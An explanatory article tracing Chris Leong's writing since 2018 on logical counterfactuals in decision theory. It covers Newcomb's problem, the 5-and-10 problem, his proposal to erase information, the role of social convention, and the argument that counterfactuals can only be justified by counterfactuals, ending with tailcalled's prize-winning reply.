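# Chris Leong on counterfactuals and logical counterfactuals in decision theory

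## Why decision theory needs counterfactuals, and how Chris Leong came to study them

A counterfactual is a claim or model about what would happen if something were different, such as "if it had rained, the match would have stopped". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) defines such claims as "conditionals concerning hypothetical possibilities", and linguists, psychologists and historians all use them. Decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, needs them because choosing between two acts means comparing what would happen under each. Chris Leong is an independent writer on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence, and on the Alignment Forum, its sister site for AI alignment research. Since 2018 he has asked what counterfactuals are, what they are for and how an agent should construct them. He began with the hardest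 cases, logical counterfactuals, in which one supposes something that contradicts a logical or mathematical fact, such as that a fixed program gives a different output from the one it gives.

The problem already arises for any deterministic agent, one whose every act follows from its makeup and its circumstances. Suppose such an agent is about to turn left at a junction. To decide well, it has to consider turning right. But it turns left in every world that has the same laws and matches the facts about the agent and its past. To imagine it turning right, we have to suppose either that a law of nature was broken or that the past was different all along, and both are awkward. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, a post about a 2023 theory by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, starts from the intuition that if you had chosen differently, you would have broken no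 law of nature and the universe would still have begun just as it did. Gallow argues that we can keep both parts of this intuition, but the post's author doubts it.

An agent's imagined alternatives might only need to be useful for ranking acts. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) take roughly this view in *Functional Decision Theory*, comparing the alternatives to notes on scratch paper. This deals with the worry that the imagined world does not exist, but it does not settle which world to imagine, and in some problems that choice makes a difference of a million dollars.

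### Newcomb's problem

The best known of them is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque. A predictor who is right about such choices 99% of the time has already put $1 million in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if not. She can no longer change the contents. The agent can take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

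| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they would cause, holding the past fixed. Let *p* be the probability that box B is full. The agent's choice cannot change *p*, so one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of *p*. The CDT agent therefore takes both boxes. The predictor can follow the same reasoning, so she leaves box B empty, and the agent typically gets only $1,000.

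Yudkowsky and Soares, then both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed functional decision theory (FDT) as a replacement. An FDT agent ranks the possible outputs of its decision procedure, taking into account every place where something computes or predicts that procedure, including the predictor's model of the agent. If the procedure outputs "one box", the predictor has very likely foreseen it, so box B is full with probability 0.99 and the expected payoff is $990,000. If the procedure outputs "two boxes", box B is full with probability 0.01 and the expected payoff is $11,000. The FDT agent therefore takes one box and usually gets $1,000,000.

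None of this requires the choice to change the past. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither causes the other to display 7336, yet someone who reads one display can be fairly sure what the other shows. They call this relation subjunctive dependence. It holds when two processes involve the same calculation, whether or not one causes the other.

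Defenders of CDT reply that the predictor is just rewarding irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she cares only about what an agent will decide, not how the agent decides it, so an agent can collect the money simply by being predictably willing to take one box. Leong accepts that agents should take one box, but he objects to the imagined worlds that FDT uses to reach that conclusion.

### Supposing that a function has another output

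CDT and FDT agents build their imagined worlds in almost the same way. A CDT agent has a graph of what causes what. It sets the node for its own act to some value and updates everything downstream, leaving the rest unchanged. An FDT agent does the same with a different node, one that stands for the output of its decision function. A CDT agent evaluates do(ACT = *a*), while an FDT agent evaluates do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*), where *P* is its beliefs, *G* is the graph and *x* is what it has observed.

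The difficulty is in *G*. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has explained how to work out causal arrows from observation and experiment. Nobody had done the same for arrows that run from a mathematical fact to the things that depend on it, and FDT takes those arrows as given. Yudkowsky and Soares call this gap "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of their theory. These arrows are also strange, because if a function outputs "one box" on some input, it does so necessarily. A world in which it outputs "two boxes" on that input is as impossible as one in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336.

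They also considered having the agent ask "what if I used a different decision function?" instead of "what if my decision function had a different output?" The new question contradicts no mathematics, but the predictor has modelled the function that the agent really uses. For the imagined prediction to match the imagined choice, the agent must also suppose that the predictor treats the real function as if it behaved like the substitute, which brings back the impossible supposition.

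Overall, they concluded that the difficulty is "technical rather than philosophical". As evidence, they pointed to mathematicians, who reasoned comfortably about suppositions such as "the twin prime conjecture is false" without knowing whether they were reasoning about a contradiction. The analogy is limited because those mathematicians didn't know the answer, while an agent that can read its own source code may be able to work out what it will do, and serious problems arise when it can.

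### The 5-and-10 problem

In ordinary logic, "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false. For example, "If 6288 + 1048 = 1, then the moon is made of cheese" is true, and would be true with any other ending. An agent that can prove it will not do X can therefore prove anything about the consequences of X. Conditional probability fails too, because the probability of B given A is P(A and B) divided by P(A), which is 0/0 if the agent is certain that it will not do A.

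*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how bad the result can be even for a choice that should be easy. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The agent is a program that knows its own code and the code of its world, which pays whatever amount the agent outputs. It spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I output 5, I get *x*, and if I output 10, I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it outputs 5. Otherwise it outputs 10. One would expect the agent to find no such proof and take the $10.

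It takes the $5. The argument uses Löb's theorem from mathematical logic: if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. In this case, S is the sentence "if I output 5, I get 5, and if I output 10, I get 0".

1. Suppose that S is provable. Then the agent, searching for long enough, finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it outputs 5.
2. In that case the first half of S is true, because the agent outputs 5 and gets 5. The second half is true as well, because the agent does not output 10, and a conditional with a false "if" part is true.
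3. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent can carry out this reasoning itself.
4. By Löb's theorem, S is therefore provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Every line is valid, and S is true of this agent because the agent acts on it, so more careful deduction will never expose an error. But S is useless as a guide to what the agent would have received by taking the $10.

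The obvious fixes only partly help. If the agent looks for the shortest proofs first, it will take the $10 in this tiny world. But spurious proofs can be short too, and the spurious proof becomes the shortest if someone rewrites the world's program in an equivalent form that is harder to predict. Making the agent slightly unsure of its own behaviour ensures that the probabilities are defined, but they may not be sensible. An agent that nearly always goes left might conclude that only a cosmic ray hitting its circuits could send it right, and that it would then be insane and come to harm. If it goes left for that reason, its reasoning is faulty even if left was the better path.

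A third patch is to make the agent try each act at occasional, unpredictable moments and learn from what happens. This works in many cases, but Demski and Garrabrant give a counterexample in which an agent applies for a job as a security guard and the interviewer can read its source code. A rare random theft might benefit the agent, because the interviewer could not have predicted it or would not bother to punish a single theft. But the agent would lose the job if it stole routinely, so its experiments would lead it to the wrong conclusion about ordinary theft.

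All of these cases involve what Demski and Garrabrant call embedded agency, in which an agent is part of the world it models. A player outside a video game can treat the game as a function from button presses to results and try out different presses. An embedded agent has no such function to query, because its own choice is a fact about the world that it may be able to deduce.

People looking at the 5-and-10 problem from outside see the right answer immediately, and Demski and Garrabrant have a good explanation of why. Whoever writes the problem down has already divided the world into an agent and a place where the agent goes, and can then try a different agent in that place. Making that division is most of what it takes to solve the problem. Demski and Garrabrant also consider the response that counterfactuals are subjective, something agents make up. They reply that this may be true, but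 intelligent agents still make decisions somehow, and calling their method subjective doesn't explain what it is.

### Leong's way in

Leong first attempted an answer in August 2018, using a small example he called the Co-operation Game. Two people each choose A or B. A predictor knows that each will choose A on hearing either that the other person will choose A or that the other person will make the same choice as they do. If the first player hears that the other will choose A, she has no reason to treat the other's choice as depending on hers. If the second player hears that the other will make the same choice as him, he should treat the other's choice as changing with his. The people and the choices are the same throughout, but only the second player sees a dependence. Leong concluded that logical counterfactuals have more to do with what you know about the world than with the world itself.

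A few months later, Leong (2019) qualified this in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*. He observed that an agent sometimes knows so much that only one choice is consistent with its knowledge. Its actual state of knowledge is then no help, so it has to reason from an imagined one. The post acknowledges support from the EA Hotel and mentions no grant. The EA Hotel, now called CEEALAR, is in Blackpool, England, and gives free or subsidised room and board to people working on projects connected with effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good with limited resources.

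GreaterWrong's *Counterfactuals*, an index of LessWrong posts on the subject, lists seventeen by Leong between August 2018 and December 2022. These are the ones that carry the main line of his thinking:

- 6 August 2018, *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*: a predictor can have a prediction about a situation that could never arise, if it simulates the agent's response to an input representing that situation.
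- 14 August 2018, *Logical Counterfactuals & the Co-operation Game*: the example above.
- 16 December 2018, *What are some concrete problems about logical counterfactuals?*: a request to readers for cases.
- 30 January 2019, *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*: an agent should erase information until more than one choice is consistent with what remains.
- 30 November 2019, *Counterfactuals as a matter of Social Convention*: convention settles part of what the alternative worlds contain.
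- 5 June 2021, *The Nature of Counterfactuals*: only other counterfactuals can justify counterfactuals.
- 5 April 2022, *Results: Circular Dependency of Counterfactuals Prize*: the outcome of a $1,000 prize for work on that argument.
- 5 August 2022, *Counterfactuals are Confusing because of an Ontological Shift*: the confusion comes from carrying an old idea of choice into a new picture of what exists.
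- 21 December 2022, *Decisions: Ontologically Shifting to Determinism*: how to fit decisions into a deterministic world.

Nearly all of this is philosophy, and Leong deliberately used very little formal machinery. In the January 2019 post, he said he wanted a strong philosophical foundation first and hoped that formalisation would follow. To explain why such a foundation matters, he cited Sam Barnett's 2017 post *Motivating a Semantics of Logical Counterfactuals*, which came from a summer programme on AI run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Applied Rationality.

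Leong's own post gives another reason. FDT has the agent ask what the world would be like if *f*(*x*) were *b*, when in fact *f*(*x*) is *a*. Leong argued that this question, read literally, doesn't make sense. It can only be about changes to the map (the agent's model), never directly about the territory (the world the model describes). So if a formal method returns an answer, its answer must be to a similar but well-defined question. One such method derives consequences from "*f*(*x*) = *b*" and adds a rule that stops the agent before it reaches a contradiction. Leong granted that this might be more convenient to implement, but he still wanted an account of what the answers were about, in order to justify the method.

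This puts him at odds with Yudkowsky and Soares about what kind of problem it is, and the 5-and-10 problem partly supports him. In that problem, the agent's formal method works exactly as designed, yet the agent takes the $5 instead of the $10. It lacks a standard for telling a sensible "if I took the $10" from a spurious one, and a better proof search won't supply that standard. The drawback of Leong's order of work is that an informal standard is hard to test. He described his own exploration as "mainly informal", and left open exactly when an agent can find information whose erasure yields consistent alternatives.

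## The 2019 proposal: erase information until several consistent choices remain

In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Leong wanted imagined worlds without contradictions, which he called raw counterfactuals. To build one, you start with a causal model of the real world and alter parts of it until a different choice is consistent with everything else, including the agent's past. CDT agents instead use what he called decision counterfactuals, which keep the past and change only the choice.

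His example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose you in fact defect. In the decision counterfactual where you cooperate, you are the kind of person who defects until the moment of choice, and then "you magically cooperate". In the raw counterfactual, you were a more cooperative person all along. Leong thought that only raw counterfactuals can show what could have been, because decision counterfactuals involve worlds that contradict themselves and so are impossible.

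Decision counterfactuals are still useful as approximations. Tracing a different choice back through the past would take a lot of work, in practical problems we don't have the data, and the result would usually be the same. For example, the kind of person who takes an umbrella and the kind who leaves it at home face the same weather. The approximation fails when changing the past changes something the payoff depends on. In Newcomb's problem, a different choice requires a different earlier self, and the predictor based her prediction on that earlier self, so the contents of box B have to change too.

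FDT agents change the prediction along with the choice, but they still suppose that *f*(*x*) = *b* when *f*(*x*) is actually *a*. Leong instead proposed replacing *f* with a different function, *f′*, which does output *b* on *x* and resembles *f* in other ways. The replacement is made in the agent and in every process that depends on the same calculation. Unlike in the swap that Yudkowsky and Soares considered, the agent in the imagined world has always run *f′*, so the predictor there modelled *f′* too. This removes the contradiction, but Leong called the required similarities between *f′* and *f* "as of yet unstated".

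He also distinguished external problems from reflective ones. In an external problem, an observer outside the situation asks which decision maximises utility (a measure of how good an outcome is for the agent). In a reflective problem, an agent that knows its own source code asks which decision maximises utility for a utility maximiser. That question usually has only one consistent answer, since a utility maximiser takes the best option unless there is a tie. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, by contrast, an outside observer can imagine one-boxing and two-boxing agents, both consistent with the description, and see that the one-boxers do better without erasing any information.

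### Transparent Newcomb's problem

In this version both boxes are transparent. A perfect predictor has put $1 million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent, on seeing it full, would take only that box. If you walk in and see the million, she predicted that you would one-box, and since she is never wrong, you will. You should therefore one-box, because it is the only thing you can do. Leong considered this answer true but boring, because it gives no insight into why one-boxing is a good idea. He later called this kind of problem trivial in *Reference Post* (2020).

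To get a real comparison, he erased information:

1. Erase what the agent is going to choose.
2. Erase the sight of the million too, because it gives the choice away.
3. List the agents that are consistent with what remains. A one-boxer sees a full box and gets $1,000,000. A two-boxer sees an empty box B and gets $1,000.
4. Compare them. One-boxing wins by $999,000.

Leong acknowledged that this changes the question from one about an agent who sees a million to one about whoever reaches the end of the problem, whatever they see.

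A defender of two-boxing will object to that change. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz complains that in such a case you can see that the million is there, yet FDT treats this as irrelevant. Leong can reply that no agent could follow the advice to take both boxes here, since a perfect predictor never shows a two-boxer the million.

However, this reply works only if the predictor is perfect. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent who sees the million can consistently take both boxes, because the prediction may have been wrong. When several choices are consistent, Leong's rule is to pick the one with the highest utility, which here is taking both boxes for $1,001,000. Read literally, his method has an agent one-box against a perfect predictor and two-box against one who errs once in a million cases. He could also erase the sight of the million when the predictor is imperfect, and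 one-boxers would then come out ahead on average, as they do in the ordinary problem. But he would need a new reason for erasing it, because there was already more than one consistent choice.

### Predicting an agent who could never be there

Leong also noted "a slight hitch". Before leaving box B empty, the predictor has to work out what a two-boxer would do on seeing it full. But no two-boxer ever sees it full, so the supposition is contradictory and any answer follows from it.

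He had dealt with this in *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* (2018), using a problem called Parfit's Hitchhiker. A driver finds you in the desert and will take you to town only if she predicts that you will pay her when you get there. You lose 1,000,000 units of utility if you are left in the desert and 50 if you pay. It is hard to say what someone who never pays would do in town, because a perfect predictor would never take them there.

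One could allow a small chance of error. Suppose the driver draws a number from 1 to 10,000 and, if it is 1, gives everyone a lift, whether or not they would pay. Then people who never pay sometimes reach town, and it makes sense to ask what they do there. Leong didn't think this was enough, because an agent may reasonably treat a perfect predictor differently from a nearly perfect one.

He fixed this by distinguishing a situation from an input that represents it. A program that never pays can't be in town, but the driver can feed it the observations it would have in town and see what it outputs. In his formal version, one algorithm turns observations into a label for a world, and a second turns the label into an act. The second algorithm gives an answer even if the label stands for a world this agent could never be in, and the driver predicts that answer. An agent that never pays outputs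 "don't pay", so the driver leaves it in the desert and it loses 1,000,000, while an agent that always pays loses 50.

Leong later noticed that updateless decision theory (UDT) already contained something very similar. A UDT agent evaluates whole maps from inputs to actions instead of first updating on what it sees. When a reader of the 2019 post asked how forgetting differed from being updateless, Leong answered that UDT takes the links between choices as given, while he was investigating how to find them.

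Another commenter doubted that inputs solve everything, since an agent may learn how it will act from its own reasoning, and preferred to let agents consider impossible acts directly. Suppose a predictor serves you only meals she predicts you will eat. You should be the sort of agent who refuses meals you dislike, even though you know, once a meal is in front of you, that you will eat it. Leong was willing to describe this in terms of inputs, but not to say that anyone literally makes their own situation impossible.

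Inputs also complicate his comparison of one-boxers with two-boxers. The predictor tests only the response to a full box, and an agent might respond differently to an empty one. There are four policies:

| If box B is full | If box B is empty | What the agent sees | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take one box | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Take one box | Take both | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take one box | Empty | $0 |
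| Take both | Take both | Empty | $1,000 |

One-boxing on a full box still pays more. But if *f* always takes one box, the question of what it would have received by taking both on seeing the million has two answers unless we have a standard of similarity. If *f′* differs from *f* only in that response, it finds an empty box, takes it alone and gets nothing. If *f′* always takes both boxes, it gets $1,000.

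### A second choice after the boxes

The difference is only $1,000 in this example, but it reverses the verdict in a two-stage variant that Leong described. In that variant, the agent chooses between $1,000 and $2,000 after one-boxing, and between $0 and $10 million after two-boxing.

| First choice | Second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| One box | $2,000 | $1,002,000 |
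| Both boxes | $0 | $1,000 |
| Both boxes | $10,000,000 | $10,001,000 |

If we erase everything about how the agent decides, neither first choice has a single value. One-boxing looks at least $1 million better than an *f′* that takes both boxes and then $0, but about $9 million worse than an *f′* that takes both boxes and then the $10 million.

If we instead remember that the agent is a utility maximiser, that settles the later choices, at $2,000 and $10 million, and two-boxing is better. A utility maximiser will then certainly two-box, so one-boxing contradicts what we have remembered, and two-boxing is the only consistent option left.

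Leong's solution is to evaluate policies that cover all three decisions: which boxes to take, what to pick after one-boxing and what to pick after two-boxing. There are eight such policies, and each has a definite total. The best policies take both boxes and then pick the $10 million. The comparison never uses the fact that the agent is a utility maximiser, so we can safely erase that fact. Because we compare all the policies, we also don't need a standard of similarity in this case to decide which is closest to *f*.

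### The 5-and-10 problem and fair problems

In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent that remembers it is a utility maximiser can only take the $10, so it has nothing to decide. Leong's answer is for the agent to forget everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability *p* and the $10 with probability 1 − *p*. Its expected payoff is then 5*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 10 − 5*p*, which is highest when *p* is 0. The agent therefore takes the $10 without having to experiment at random.

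This gives the right answer, but the formula assumes that we have already separated the agent from the world that pays it. Demski and Garrabrant had pointed out that this separation is most of the difficulty. The commenter who favoured impossible acts raised a similar worry, that Leong was treating erasure as a tool for theorists and not as something agents do. On the commenter's view, a theorist can leave a hole in the world and try different agents in it, but once an agent is in place, the world it faces has no hole. Leong replied that he was still trying to understand what a good decision is. He would have been happy with a criterion that let an outside evaluator say whether an agent had chosen well.

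Some proof-based agents avoid the 5-and-10 problem with a "chicken rule", which says that if the agent proves it will take a certain action, it must take a different one. If its logic proves only truths, the agent therefore never finds such a proof. Leong saw rules like this as tricks that let an agent act as if it had forgotten information it still has.

In a later comment thread about his $1,000 prize, he argued that spurious proofs arise only because people use the "if" of logic in place of the "if" of counterfactuals, and that almost any other kind of system would avoid them. Another commenter replied that evidential decision theory (EDT) can fail too. EDT agents rank acts by the outcomes they expect given that they perform them, and an EDT agent that is certain it will take the $5 has no defined expected value for taking the $10. CDT agents avoid this by imagining physically impossible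 worlds, but then a demon that would destroy the universe if anyone broke a law of physics could spoil their reasoning, even though nobody ever will. Leong conceded that the problem was broader than he had realised, though he still thought it was hard only for particular vulnerable systems. His concession helps the case for erasure, because the EDT agent fails by being certain of its own choice, and Leong wanted to erase that certainty.

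Erasing everything about an agent except its choices is safe only if nothing else about it affects the payoff. FDT's usual standard for a fair problem is similarly that the reward depends only on the agent's outputs or on predictions of them. A problem is unfair, for example, if someone rewards agents who decide by picking the alphabetically first option and punishes agents who decide by any other method.

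Leong thought this standard was too strict. Suppose a program can output A or B, and its reward depends on the output and on whether it runs for a short or a long time. A quick program could find which of the four combinations gives the highest reward, then either answer at once or wait. Leong called the problem fair in a limited sense because such a program can get the best reward. He added that fairness can come in degrees, because a program that also has to double-check its work or handle other problems may be too slow for the short options. Running time also makes it harder to choose *f′*, because a function that gives a different answer may take longer to reach it. Leong gave no rule for whether *f′* has to match *f* in speed.

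### What should be erased?

Leong concluded that logical counterfactuals are about knowing which information to erase. He suggested that if no erasure produces consistent alternatives, "you don't have a decision theory problem". His proposal therefore depends almost entirely on choosing the right information to erase, and he had no general method for that. The commenter who had questioned his use of erasure objected that forgetting has "so many free parameters" that it hardly simplifies the problem. Leong replied that the same is true of deontology and virtue ethics, and that those who allow impossible acts have no criterion for which ones count as options. The commenter didn't see this as a difficulty, because a robot's program already comes with a list of possible acts, and thought the hard part was working out what would follow from the acts the robot won't take.

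I think the commenter was right about robots, but Leong cared about the case of an outside evaluator who has only a complete description of a universe and wants to know what the agent in it could have done. The commenter's point doesn't help that evaluator.

In *How to Throw Away Information* (2019), John Wentworth cited Leong's idea and made the notion of forgetting more precise. Suppose you flip two coins, each landing 0 or 1, and want to forget everything about their sum while keeping as much other information as possible. The two results contain 2 bits of information and the sum contains 1.5, so you might hope to keep half a bit. No deterministic rule can do this, but a random one can. If you saw (0, 1), you write down 0, and if you saw (1, 0), you write down 1. Otherwise, you write down 0 or 1 at random. You can't learn anything about the sum from this note alone, but if you later learn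 that the sum was 1, you can use the note to work out which coin landed 1.

There can be several equally good ways to forget. If you want to forget only whether the sum of the two coins is odd or even, you can remember either the first coin or the second, and each choice keeps one bit. So even if Leong had a rule for what to erase, it might not determine what remains. If you see only the first coin and want to forget everything about the sum, you can't keep any information. We also have to specify what to forget before we can use Wentworth's method.

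In *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* (November 2019), Leong raised a problem of his own with the erasure approach. Requiring an agent to forget that it had seen a full box had always felt "kind of shaky" to him. A two-boxer can't see the million if the predictor is perfect and puts it there only for one-boxers, so at least one of these assumptions has to be dropped or weakened. We can weaken the assumption that the agent sees a full box, so that the agent either sees one or is the subject of the predictor's simulation of that scene. This has almost the same effect as deleting the assumption, but makes it easier to argue that the problem is still the same one. Leong now thought that the key question was which assumption to "erase or relax", and that the answer was a matter of social convention, not mathematics.

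One commenter replied with a short program in which two-boxing in the transparent problem was consistent. Leong answered that someone still had to justify the program as a formalisation, since people normally say that you see a full box, not that you or a simulation of you sees one. The commenter agreed that Leong was trying to justify an approach that people already used. Another commenter argued that no sharp line separates you from a simulation of you, so decision theory can't have different rules for each. Leong compared the simulation to a forged autograph, which is still a forgery even if it matches the original atom for atom.

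### Wording and convention

Two days later, in *Counterfactuals as a matter of Social Convention*, Leong looked at how the wording of a problem affects which facts hold in every imagined world. If we hear that Omega, the predictor, is perfect, we naturally assume that she would be right whatever we chose. But if an infallible source tells us that she will predict our choice correctly, this might be true only of the choice we actually make.

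The difference can determine the answer to Newcomb's problem. Suppose you will in fact one-box and box B is full. If Omega is right in every imagined world, then if you had two-boxed, you would have found box B empty and received $1,000. If she is right only in the actual world, box B could still be full in the imagined one, and two-boxing would pay $1,001,000.

In another of his examples, the transparent box, the statement "The box in front of you contains $1 million" is ambiguous. If it holds in every imagined world, a perfect predictor rules out two-boxing, so there are no choices to compare. But someone might say that the box contains either $0 or $1 million, and that in this case it contains $1 million. The first half would be pointless unless it also described the alternatives, so we take it to cover every imagined world and the second half to cover only the actual one. We can then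 imagine a two-boxer with an empty box without erasing any information.

Leong saw that this could count against his own proposal. Erasure may be unnecessary, because the problem already implies which facts hold everywhere. Or the real difficulty may be that the problem is ambiguous, and asking what to erase hides this. This is a serious objection to erasure as a foundation, because someone who reads the problem differently will erase different facts and may reach a different verdict.

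A commenter went further and said that there is only one world, that nothing "could have been", and that an embedded agent can only learn which of its maps are accurate, not change the world. On this view, the paired wordings mean the same thing, though some sound more confused. Leong said that this was largely his intuition too, but he thought we could still construct "a meaningful (but non-unique) notion of counterfactuals in the map". That seems right, since an agent can compare several models of a world while believing that at most one is accurate. But it still needs a reason to compare those models and not others.

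Convention is a strange place to look for such a reason, since we don't usually think good decisions depend on how people talk. Leong raised this puzzle himself and promised an answer. In a separate discussion of the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion causes both smoking and cancer and smoking itself is harmless, a reader said that counterfactuals are primarily tools for planning. Leong agreed that there was "definitely a tension" between this and his view, and said he didn't completely know how to resolve it. He suggested that the strength of the physical links between things also matters, and that convention fills in what a problem leaves ambiguous and sets which properties a counterfactual must have to count as valid. A planner would need those physical links above all, because whether an agent facing a real predictor gets $1,000,000 or $1,000 depends on how the predictor actually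 makes her predictions, not on what people usually mean by "perfect predictor".

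## The argument that counterfactuals can only be justified by counterfactuals

Leong still needed a reason to compare some imagined worlds and not others. In *The Nature of Counterfactuals* (June 2021), he argued that any such reason will itself rely on counterfactuals. He had struggled for about a year with what counterfactuals are for, and made progress when he asked the more concrete question of why agents don't construct crazy counterfactuals. What would have been wrong, for example, with expecting the world to explode if he published his post, or with filling in the future with randomly generated events?

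His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Counterfactuals are in the map. The philosopher David Lewis held that all possible worlds exist, but most people doubt this and will grant that counterfactuals are something we construct.
2. Things in the map are tools, so we construct counterfactuals for some purpose.
3. The purpose isn't to be pretty or entertaining. We avoid crazy counterfactuals because we expect agents who use them to get worse outcomes.
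4. "Worse" involves comparing worlds. Judging a single world against a standard doesn't avoid this, because to produce the standard we have to construct another world.
5. So we treat certain worlds as possible and compare how sane and crazy agents do across them, using expected value, the median outcome or some other metric.
6. But which worlds are possible? Someone might allow only our own world and one with unicorns and fountains of gold. We would object that an agent who based its decisions on those two worlds would do badly. To show this, we have to compare agents across the worlds we consider possible, which takes us back to step 5.

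Suppose an agent builds its decision theory on W, the set of worlds it considers possible, and also uses W to evaluate other agents. It will conclude that agents who use W decide optimally, and that agents who use a different set do worse whenever the difference affects their decisions.

In Newcomb's problem, for example, an agent who holds the contents of box B fixed finds that two-boxers do better, and so recommends holding the contents fixed. An agent who lets the contents change with the choice finds that one-boxers do better, and so recommends letting them change.

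### Why Leong accepted the circle

Leong thought the circle was tolerable. Any chain of justification is circular, goes on forever or stops at something unjustified, and he didn't think a circle was obviously worse than stopping. He cited Yudkowsky's essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* in support of circular epistemology.

Leong compared his view to Immanuel Kant's. Kant held that we can't avoid interpreting the world in certain ways, and that these give us the basic assumptions we need to reason at all, such as causation. Leong agreed that we have to start within some framework, and thought the concept of possibility was part of ours. It is hard to imagine physics without frictionless balls, mathematics without suppositions that may be false, or philosophy without thought experiments. But Kant also thought that we know about space and time prior to experience, and experiments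 supporting Einstein's theory of relativity later changed our minds about both. Leong therefore wanted starting assumptions that evidence could revise.

This matters because even the agent who believes in unicorns and fountains of gold can endorse its own set of worlds. If that endorsement were enough, Leong would have no answer to his question about crazy counterfactuals. One reader suggested that agents could also learn by acting and checking their predictions. That would expose many crazy expectations, but it only directly tests predictions about acts the agent takes. The agent in the 5-and-10 problem correctly predicts that it will get $5 and never finds out that it was wrong about the $10.

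Leong also appealed to evolution. He argued that humans construct counterfactuals, but that natural selection shaped how we do it, which ties our constructions to reality. He thought that counterfactuals are an evolutionary adaptation and also that they make sense only from within counterfactual reasoning. He recognised that anyone using evolution to escape this circularity would have to describe evolution without counterfactuals.

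Leong felt certain that he understood counterfactuals much better, but he struggled to see how to turn this understanding into a concrete theory, or even to say how the argument helped. One difficulty was that he had "almost no idea" how to handle circular epistemology in general.

### The prize

On 1 January 2022, Leong offered $1,000 for the best post engaging with the idea that counterfactuals make sense only from within the counterfactual perspective, and $100 for the best short piece, such as a Twitter thread. Entrants didn't have to agree with him, and could work out the consequences for decision theory, weigh the arguments for and against, review the literature or restate existing ideas more clearly. He would judge the entries himself, and if none was semi-decent he would give the money to an AI safety organisation. He set the deadline at 2 April so that nobody would mistake the contest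 for an April Fools' joke.

He said he offered the money because he hadn't had enough time to explore the idea, because working on it alone was lonely and made good feedback hard to get, and because he thought someone else might persuade more people by presenting it differently.

The announcement also contained a new version of the argument. If counterfactuals are an unavoidable part of how we see the world, we can only understand them by "looking out through them" and describing what we see. If they are instead a somewhat arbitrary system for getting around in the world, we justify the system with counterfactuals, by imagining that we adopt various frameworks and imagining the circumstances in which we might use them.

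That April, Leong awarded the $1,000 to a LessWrong writer who goes by tailcalled, for the post *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"* (January 2022).

### Tailcalled's reply

Tailcalled agreed that we make up counterfactuals but argued that causality is real. On this view, the universe began in a particular state and has evolved according to causal laws, and counterfactuals are altered versions of that process that we use to ask questions about it.

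One might object that the laws of physics only describe regularities. They work about equally well in reverse, so why say that the past produces the future? Tailcalled's answer relies on entropy, which is roughly a measure of disorder. Entropy has been increasing since the universe began, and tailcalled considered three other ways that such a history might have come about:

- The universe might have started from its final state and run backwards. But hardly any disordered final states lead back to an orderly beginning, so something would have had to pick out one of the rare exceptions.
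- Something else might have caused both the past and the future. But small changes to the early universe make huge differences later, so this common cause would need to contain the whole history of the universe, and we would then have to explain where that came from.
- The history might be a random pick from all those that obey the laws. But in the vast majority of these, entropy doesn't rise steadily.

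The argument gives a good reason to treat the past and the future differently. Whether it establishes causation is less clear, since someone could accept the orderly beginning as a brute fact and say that the rest of history fits the laws. A commenter pointed out that the orderly beginning needs explaining. Tailcalled thought the most likely loophole was the assumption that the laws are deterministic, given quantum mechanics and chaos.

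The next part of the reply concerns an AI designer, who can treat the future as a function of the code they deploy. Suppose they are choosing between two programs that behave identically, except that one follows CDT in more decisions. If a program affects the world only through its outputs, and CDT picks the outputs with the highest expected utility, then the program that follows CDT more often should do better. So a designer who already thinks causally about which program to deploy should want a program that reasons causally too.

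Tailcalled listed three assumptions and said that none of them was realistic:

- The program interacts with the world only through its inputs and outputs. If its code is on a public website, for example, others can read it and predict what it will do, and it may face problems like Newcomb's, where CDT fails.
- The program has unlimited computing power, because applying CDT exactly would take an enormous amount.
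- The designer chooses the code for the consequences of deploying it.

The first assumption excludes the cases Leong cared about most, since Newcomb's predictor responds to something other than the agent's output. Tailcalled thought dropping this assumption would probably lead to a variant of CDT that handles such leaks better, but didn't say what the variant would be.

Finally, tailcalled turned to evolution, which also designs agents. Evolution produces many organisms with slightly different genes, and some reproduce more than others, so it doesn't depend on imagining what would happen if an organism had different genes. We can therefore replace "agents do better if they reason causally" with "agents that reason causally reproduce more, and so become more common", which just describes what happened.

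The evolutionary account explains why humans reason with counterfactuals, but it justifies the practice only if causal reasoning helped our ancestors to reproduce. If causal reasoning was a side effect of something else that helped, its spread gives us no reason to trust it. Tailcalled rightly said that the descriptive fact is the same either way, but to justify the practice we have to distinguish the two cases, and "it helped" means that our ancestors would have done worse without it, which is itself a counterfactual. Tailcalled found the causal description more enlightening and conceded that Leong's circularity perhaps "sneaks back a bit" here. Our ancestors also never met perfect predictors, so natural selection may have left us with poor instincts about them.

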